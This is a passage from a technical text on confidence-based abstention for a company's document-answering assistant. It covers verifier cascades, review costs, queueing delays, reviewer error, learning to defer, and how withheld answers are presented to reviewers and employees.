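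$$\pi_1(1-\pi_1)\left(A_1-\tfrac12\right)-\pi_2(1-\pi_2)\left(A_2-\tfrac12\right).$$

Suppose the first model is right 70% of the time, the second is right 85% of the time, and $A_1$ is 0.8. If the score does not predict the second model's errors, $A_2$ is 0.5 and the gain is 6.3 percentage points. If the two models tend to fail on the same questions and $A_2$ is 0.7, the gain falls to 3.75 points, because both models get many of the deferred questions wrong.

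This also limits the value of adding stages. Across five benchmarks, Bouchard's two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2 to 8 points. Allowing more than two models did not improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. In simulations, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks when the confidence score was very accurate and reflected only the current model's errors. The gain disappeared when the score also reflected difficulty that the models shared.

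Saeed and colleagues cite Rao and Callison-Burch's finding that decision models and language-model judges fail on the same items. In the earlier result for Jev, judges repeated 96% of its most confident errors. For Decider, a decision model from Perplexity, they repeated 86.5%, compared with 47.9% expected if the errors were independent. More expensive judges from the same three providers still repeated 95% of Jev's confident errors. On every task with a graded scale, the share of repeated errors was highest among Jev's most confident verdicts, which are the ones a cascade keeps.

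Rao and Callison-Burch then replayed cascades that began with a decision model and deferred uncertain verdicts to one of the low-priced judges. Even when they chose the threshold using the test cases, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. But on seven of nine sets, a cascade that started with Jev matched the best language-model judge for less than half its cost.

Li, Miao and colleagues had better results with GPT-6 as the second judge. With a threshold fixed in advance, their cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone. The difference probably comes from the tasks as well as the stronger judge. Rao and Callison-Burch's graded scales may depend on conventions that the human raters knew and the models did not, so another model would have the same problem. On JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, Jev made 75 errors in 350 pairs.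 GPT-6 made 24, so it correctly judged at least 51 of the pairs that Jev got wrong.

The company needs to know the second verifier's catch rate on withheld answers, and the confident errors don't measure that. Jev's verdicts with confidence below 0.6 are a closer comparison. GPT-6 was right on 63 (66%) of the 96 that Jev got wrong. If the company's second verifier did no better, selective risk would be about 7%.

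### Choosing which answers to check again

A second check can raise total costs even if it is free to run. With the company's costs of 10 for an error and 1 for a review, sending all 400 withheld answers to perfect reviewers gives a total cost of 600. With the verifier that catches 80% of unsupported answers, the 44 errors cost 440 and the 124 reviews cost 124, for a total of 564. That saves 36, so the company would gain only if each of the 400 checks cost less than 0.09. With the 60% verifier, the total is 780 even if the checks are free. A free verifier that clears 90% of sound answers has to catch at least 77% of unsupported ones to break even.

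The company can do better by checking only some of the withheld answers again. For an answer with probability $p$ of being unsupported, the 80% verifier leads to an expected cost of

$$p\,(0.8\times1+0.2\times10)+(1-p)(0.1\times1)=0.1+2.7p,$$

plus the price of the check. A direct review costs 1, so even a free check is worthwhile only if $p$ is below one-third. The two bands between 0.5 and 0.8 qualify, at 12% and 28%, but the band below 0.5, where 60% of answers are unsupported, does not.

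If the company sends the lowest 100 answers straight to people and the other 300 to the second verifier, the system releases 828 answers with 32 errors. Selective risk is 3.9%, the total cost falls to 492 plus the price of 300 checks, and people review 172 answers. The upper bound on selective risk is 5.2%, so the company would need more labelled answers or a slightly stricter threshold to certify this design at 5%. The calculation assumes that the verifier works equally well in both bands. If the two stages make the same errors, the verifier may catch fewer of the unsupported answers that scored just below 0.8, so the company should measure the catch rate in each band.

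## Passing abstentions to people

The design at the end of the previous section sends 172 of every 1,000 answers to human reviewers. Without the second verifier, reviewers receive all 400 answers that score below 0.8. If the assistant produces 1,000 answers a day and each review takes five minutes, those 400 reviews take about 33 hours a day, and in 280 of them (70%) the reviewer finds nothing wrong.

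### Reviews as working hours

| Threshold | Reviews a day | Hours | Unsupported answers among them | Minutes per unsupported answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 50 | 132 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 33 | 120 | 17 |
| 0.7 | 250 | 21 | 102 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 8 | 60 | 8 |

The averages in the last column don't show how much extra work each increase in the threshold requires. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 12.5 hours of work and sends a reviewer 18 more unsupported answers, or 42 minutes per additional unsupported answer. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 83 minutes for each.

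*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which concerns content moderation, calculates the cost of review by multiplying total review time by the reviewers' hourly pay. It then uses this cost and the cost of an undetected error to set the threshold on held-out data. If the company's reviewers cost $36 an hour, a five-minute review costs $3, and an unsupported answer costs $30 at the running example's ratio of 10 to 1. A company that put the harm at $400 should review even the top band, where 2% of answers are unsupported.

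Estimates of review time need checking. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied a model that detects animals in wildlife-camera photographs and passes the uncertain ones to people. They project that deferring 1% of photographs would take at most 3 hours of human time a month, compared with 302 hours to review all 109,000. But the 302-hour figure is based on ten seconds per photograph, although they report that an easy one takes about one second. By the paper's own timings, reviewing everything would take about 33 hours, so deferral would save about nine-tenths of the work instead of 99%. Both savings are projected, not measured in a working system.

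### A queue close to capacity

Suppose the company's team can clear 420 reviews a day, slightly more than the 400 that arrive. A simple queueing model estimates how long an answer waits. It treats the whole team as one fast reviewer, and it assumes that answers arrive at random during the working day and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long. If $\lambda$ answers arrive a day and the team can clear $\mu$, the mean time from arrival to decision is

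$$T = \frac{1}{\mu-\lambda} = \frac{1}{420-400} = \frac{1}{20}\text{ day},$$

or 24 minutes of an eight-hour day. A more realistic model, with four or five separate reviewers who have the same total capacity, gives 26 or 27 minutes.

| Abstention rate | Arrivals a day | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 380 | 12 minutes |
| 40% | 400 | 24 minutes |
| 41% | 410 | 48 minutes |
| 41.5% | 415 | 96 minutes |
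| 43% | 430 | no stable average; the queue grows by about 10 answers a day |

A small change in the mix of questions can give the team more abstentions than it can handle. In the earlier example with two document types, the assistant withheld 50% of answers about scanned contracts and 37.5% of answers about typed documents. If scanned contracts rose from 20% to 36% of questions, the overall abstention rate would reach the team's full capacity of 42%. Selective risk would still be below the 5% limit at that point.

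Waiting time also depends on how much review times vary. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait before a review begins:

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\times\frac{1+c^2}{2}\times s.$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the team's capacity in use, $s$ is the average time the team needs per answer, and $c^2$ is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. For the company, the first factor is 20. The team works on several answers at once, so $s$ is 1.14 minutes. With exponential review times, $c^2$ is 1 and the wait is 23 minutes. If every review took the same time, the wait would be 11 minutes. If a few very long reviews raised $c^2$ to 3 without changing the average review time, the wait would be 46 minutes.

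Errors that escape review can cause long cases, because they come back later as complaints and corrections. In an example by Bartolucci and Vivo, AI drafts cut the average human time per task from 60 to 51 minutes, but 15% of them return for lengthy repairs. With one new task every two hours, their formula shows the average wait rising from 33 minutes without the drafts to 42 with them.

### Shorter reviews under pressure

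A queue can also shrink because reviewers stop checking properly. Bartolucci and Vivo show mathematically why this can be a rational response to congestion. Let $\pi$ be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a draft contains an error, $K$ the cost of an escaped error, $\kappa$ the rate at which review reduces the remaining risk, and $\theta$ the cost of a unit of the reviewer's time. The reviewer should check the draft only if

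$$\pi > \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}.$$

When the queue lengthens, each minute spent on one draft delays more of the others, so the cut-off $\theta$ rises. Reviewers then check fewer drafts and spend less time on each. In one numerical example, risky drafts become more common and the resulting congestion raises the cut-off from 10.6% to 32.9%. A reviewer would check all three of the company's withheld bands, where 12%, 28% and 60% of answers are unsupported, at the lower cut-off but only the 60% band at the higher one. The parameters are illustrative, and Bartolucci and Vivo did not test the model on a real team.

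*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study of patent examiners who got less time for each application when they were promoted. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

The company could overlook a similar decline if it tracked only waiting times. Suppose a five-minute review misses 20% of unsupported answers, and each minute of review catches the same share of those still undetected. A three-minute review would then miss 38%. The team could clear 700 answers a day instead of 420, and the queue would almost disappear, but reviewers would approve 46 unsupported answers a day instead of 24.

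Naito proposes a cap on the work admitted for review in each period, with a waiting route for the excess. Naito measures work by features such as pages, claims and references, because one long submission can take as much time as several short ones. Hiring alone only postpones the problem if the workload keeps growing by a fixed percentage. At 30% growth a year, doubling the team's capacity would cover 2.6 years of growth, and the company's present 5% spare capacity would last just over two months. The proposal is theoretical, and Naito calls its central constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. It also concerns institutions that anyone can send work to, such as patent offices and courts, whereas a company can limit how many people use its assistant.

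Other methods build the limit into the choice of who handles each case. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) learns which person or model is good at which cases while keeping each within a long-run limit. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a reviewer's accuracy as changing with the amount of work already done, and sets upper and lower limits on that work. At the company, a reviewer's sixtieth answer of the day might need a different rule from the first.

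### A threshold that follows the backlog

An operator can also have the system defer fewer answers when the review queue is long. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) derive the best such rule. The system defers an answer only if the expected loss from releasing it is higher than the loss from deferring it, which combines the cost of the review with the extra waiting it causes for later cases.

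For the company, a review costs 1 and an error costs 10, so when the queue is empty, an answer is worth reviewing if its chance of error is above 10%. If the backlog adds 0.5 to the cost of another review, this cutoff rises to 15%, and the system releases answers in the band where 12% are unsupported. If the backlog adds 2, the cutoff rises to 30%, and the system also releases answers in the 28% band.

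The method has to estimate how often the model is right at each confidence level, but it gets labels only for answers that people review. If the first few answers at some level happen to be right, a simple system can start releasing answers at that level without review. It then gets no more labels for that level and can't correct an estimate that was too high. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a lower confidence bound on the model's accuracy, which is close to zero when there are few labels. The system sends answers at each level to reviewers until it has enough evidence to release them.

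Tests of the method used simulated queues, with two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical questions. In a test with 50,000 medical questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when reviewers finished each case before the next arrived, but it reduced costs when they were slower. The simulated reviewers never made mistakes.

When the queue is full, the simulation also releases the model's answer without review, however low its confidence. The company should not copy this rule, because it would release answers from a band in which 60% are unsupported. Even a milder version would lower the threshold to 0.7 on busy days, and 0.7 failed the company's certification test. The company can instead relieve the queue without breaking the 5% limit by refusing some questions. In the earlier comparison, refusing the 100 answers that score below 0.5 was slightly cheaper than reviewing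 them. It would also reduce arrivals to 300 a day and the mean time to a decision from 24 minutes to 4 in the single-reviewer model, or to about 6 with four separate reviewers.

If the team can review only some of the withheld answers, the riskiest are not always the best ones to choose. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking answers by the chance that they are wrong, what a reviewer could do about the error, the harm it could cause and the cost of review. A guess about jury service, which the staff handbook never mentions, may be the riskiest answer in the queue, but a reviewer who has only the handbook cannot correct it. With a budget to review 20% of outputs, this ranking and a ranking by risk alone scored almost the same on one measure of errors caught. The new ranking did better on a second measure, the harm remaining after review, but that result depends on the benchmark's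 assumptions about which types of error reviewers can fix.

### Reviewers who miss errors

Chow's rule gave the company a dividing line of 10% on the assumption that reviewers never make mistakes. Suppose they miss 20% of unsupported answers. For an answer with probability $p$ of being unsupported, releasing it costs $10p$, and reviewing it costs $1 + 0.2\times10p = 1+2p$. Review is cheaper only when

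$$10p > 1+2p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 12.5\%.$$

In general, if reviewers miss a share $m$ of errors, the dividing line is $C_A/\big((1-m)\,C_E\big)$. In the 0.7 to 0.8 band, 12% of answers are unsupported, which is now just below the line, so the best threshold moves from 0.8 to 0.7.

| Threshold | Errors released without review | Errors reviewers miss | Total cost | Total cost with perfect reviewers |
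|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 26.4 | 944 | 680 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 24.0 | 840 | **600** |
| 0.7 | 38 | 20.4 | **834** | 630 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 12.0 | 1,020 | 900 |

The two best thresholds are now 0.7 and 0.8, and 0.7 costs only 6 less. At 0.7, reviewers check 150 fewer answers each day, but about 58 unsupported answers reach employees, compared with 44 at 0.8. A saving of 6 is a poor reason to exceed the 5% limit, so the company should stay at 0.8 if it can staff the reviews.

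*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) includes the same kind of reviewer error in the cost of deferral and derives the highest price at which deferral is still worthwhile. In the company's 0.7 to 0.8 band, 150 reviews prevent 14.4 errors that would have cost 144 in total, so each review is worth 0.96, slightly less than its price of 1. The paper's benchmark uses 15 tabular datasets, such as credit and medical records, with assumed rates of reviewer error.

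Reviewers also sometimes reject correct answers. If they reject 5% of them, and each rejection counts as a loss of 2 for an employee, the dividing line rises again, to 13.6%.

The company can measure the miss rate by adding labelled answers to the queue without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If it plants 100 unsupported answers and the reviewers miss 20, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%. The dividing line would then be between 11.5% and 14.1%, so the company still wouldn't know what to do with a 12% band. The planted answers should come from the withheld bands, because reviewers may catch obvious errors but miss the ones that nearly passed the threshold.

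### Learning to defer

An average miss rate does not show that reviewers know some subjects better than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer", in which the decision to pass a case to a person depends on the accuracy of both the model and the person. In the paper's example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, so an ordinary abstention rule would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain prediction. For illnesses that the doctor knows well, the model should defer more readily than it would based on its own confidence alone.

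They prove that abstention with a fixed penalty is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same for every input. The company's original calculation, which assumed perfect reviewers and a price of 1 per review, is an example. They also note that if reviewers are biased against a group of people, deferring that group's cases can make the whole system less fair. Their experiments used simulated decision-makers.

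Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the rule that minimizes errors when review is free: defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. With the company's costs, let $p_M$ be the chance that the assistant's answer is wrong and $p_R$ the chance that an error remains after review. The company should defer when

$$p_M - p_R > \frac{C_A}{C_E} = 0.1.$$

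Suppose the 0.5 to 0.7 band contains questions about leave and leases, and the assistant's answers are wrong 28% of the time on both. After review, 3% of the leave answers are still wrong, but 25% of the lease answers are, because the reviewers have no legal training. Review reduces the error rate by 25 percentage points for leave and by only 3 for leases, so the company should send the reviewers the leave questions but not the lease questions.

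The basic form of learning to defer assumes that either the model or the person must decide every case. Under that assumption, it would release the lease answers, 28% of which are wrong. A document assistant can also refuse to answer or send the question to a lawyer, and either would usually be better than releasing these answers.

Training the model first and comparing its error rate with the expert's only afterwards can waste some of the model's capacity. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases. The expert handles the larger group perfectly, and the model is so simple that it can learn only one group well. If the model is trained alone, it fits both groups badly. Training it together with the deferral rule allows it to fit the smaller group well, because the larger group can go to the expert. Their training method treats "defer" as one more possible output and rewards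 it on examples that the expert got right.

A company that buys access to a language model usually can't retrain it this way, but it can still estimate $p_M$ and $p_R$ from labelled answers and a record of its reviewers' decisions. It has to estimate them separately for each type of question, because a reviewer who is right 95% of the time overall may do much worse on the hard questions that reach the queue.

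### How people judge deferred cases

Records of past decisions may be misleading if people judge a case differently once they know that a model has deferred it. Bondi and colleagues tested whether people do so by asking 198 participants to judge 80 of the wildlife photographs each. The model had deferred on all of these photographs, and the researchers selected them so that its predictions were right half the time. For each photograph, participants saw only that the model had deferred, only its prediction, both, or neither.

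Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they saw neither the deferral message nor the model's prediction. When they were told only that the model had deferred, they were right 61.9% of the time, perhaps because they expected a difficult photograph and looked more carefully. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over photographs with and without the deferral message.

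When the model had misjudged a photograph, showing participants its prediction alone reduced their accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. When the model had judged correctly, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points. The photographs that the model misjudged were also harder for people. Without seeing any prediction, participants were right on 50.5% of them, compared with 66.3% of those the model had judged correctly.

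If these effects carried over to the company, showing reviewers the assistant's draft would slightly raise their overall accuracy, because 70% of the withheld answers are sound. Reviewers would wrongly reject about 14 fewer sound answers a day but approve about 10 more unsupported ones. If each rejected sound answer counts as a loss of 2 and each error as a loss of 10, the company would avoid losses of about 29 a day but add about 104. The calculation is only a rough guide, since judging whether a photograph contains an animal is very different from checking a paragraph against a handbook.

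A medical experiment found a different effect of telling people that a model has abstained. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination, and a model gave a separate prediction for each condition. One group of clinicians saw every prediction. For the other group, the system replaced the wrong predictions, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers the conditions on which the system would abstain, so the predictions shown in its second row were mostly wrong.

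| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model had deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

When wrong predictions were hidden, clinicians gave unnecessary treatments about as often as they did without AI, but they still missed more of the necessary ones. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, while the difference in overall accuracy (55% versus 62%) was not. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a deferral on a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though everyone in the group had first confirmed that a deferral was not evidence either way. The share of missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used such tools before, compared with 13 among the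 others, but the study was too small to test that difference.

The results of the two experiments are consistent if a partial abstention is more misleading than a complete one. In the wildlife study, the model gave either its single prediction or nothing. The clinicians saw predictions for some conditions but not others, which is similar to reading an answer from which a system has deleted individual claims. If the system deletes one of three rules about carrying over leave, an employee may assume that the remaining two are the only ones.

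Both experiments used classifiers that give a label or a score. A language model's draft also contains wording, reasons and citations, which could make its errors more persuasive or easier to find. The company can test this on its own labelled answers by showing the draft to a random half of its reviewers and comparing the two groups' accuracy and minutes per review.

### What the reviewer sees

To rely less on the draft, reviewers could read the question and the source passages first, note their own answer, and only then open the draft. They would catch more errors if the wildlife results carry over, but each review would take longer. At seven minutes per review instead of five, the team could clear only 300 answers a day, and the queue would grow by 100 a day. The company might therefore use this procedure only for questions where an error does serious harm, such as those about dismissal.

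For the rest, the reviewer needs the question, the draft, the claim that scored lowest and the passages the checker compared it with. Like the labellers, the reviewer should be able to search the other documents. The screen should also show the reason for the abstention, because a reviewer who sees "No passage covers jury service" needs to search differently from one who sees "two documents disagree about leave".

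Reviewers also need more choices than "approve" and "reject". They need to be able to correct one wrong figure, record that the documents don't settle the question, or pass the question to someone who knows more. Their decisions can serve as labels for the withheld answers, but only if unsupported answers are recorded separately from badly written ones.

The reviewer's decision must control what the user receives. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the system, from an effective gate, which prevents the system from acting. The company can test its gate by rejecting a planted answer and checking that no employee can open it.

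### What the user is told, and when nobody can review

The message should tell the waiting employee that the assistant has withheld an answer, that a person is checking it, and when to expect a reply. It should also explain that the delay doesn't indicate what the answer will be. An employee who asks whether unused leave carries over and reads only "no answer available" may conclude that it doesn't carry over.

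The mean time to a decision is a poor figure to promise employees. In the simple queueing model, it is 24 minutes, but 37% of employees wait longer than that and 5% wait longer than 72 minutes. Telling them "usually within 75 minutes" would be safer, as long as the company updates the figure when the queue grows. Employees with urgent questions also need a name or telephone number to contact.

Showing the employee the draft in the meantime is risky, even with a warning that nobody has checked it. In the wildlife results, people followed wrong predictions on cases that they found difficult themselves. An employee usually knows less about the subject than a reviewer and may act on the draft before the correction arrives.

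The company needs a separate rule for nights and holidays. Suppose 100 of the 400 withheld answers arrive overnight and the other 300 during the working day. The team can handle only 120 more answers than arrive during the day, so it needs nearly seven of its eight hours to clear the overnight backlog. Halfway through the day, about 40 answers are still waiting, so an employee who asks then waits about three-quarters of an hour, unless the team takes urgent questions first. The company could instead refuse low-scoring questions outside working hours and suggest the relevant page of the handbook or a person to contact in the morning.

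If a review misses its deadline, the system should keep withholding the answer and tell the employee that nobody has checked it. Some approval software approves a request automatically when time runs out. With that setting, an overloaded queue would release unchecked answers, 30% of them unsupported.
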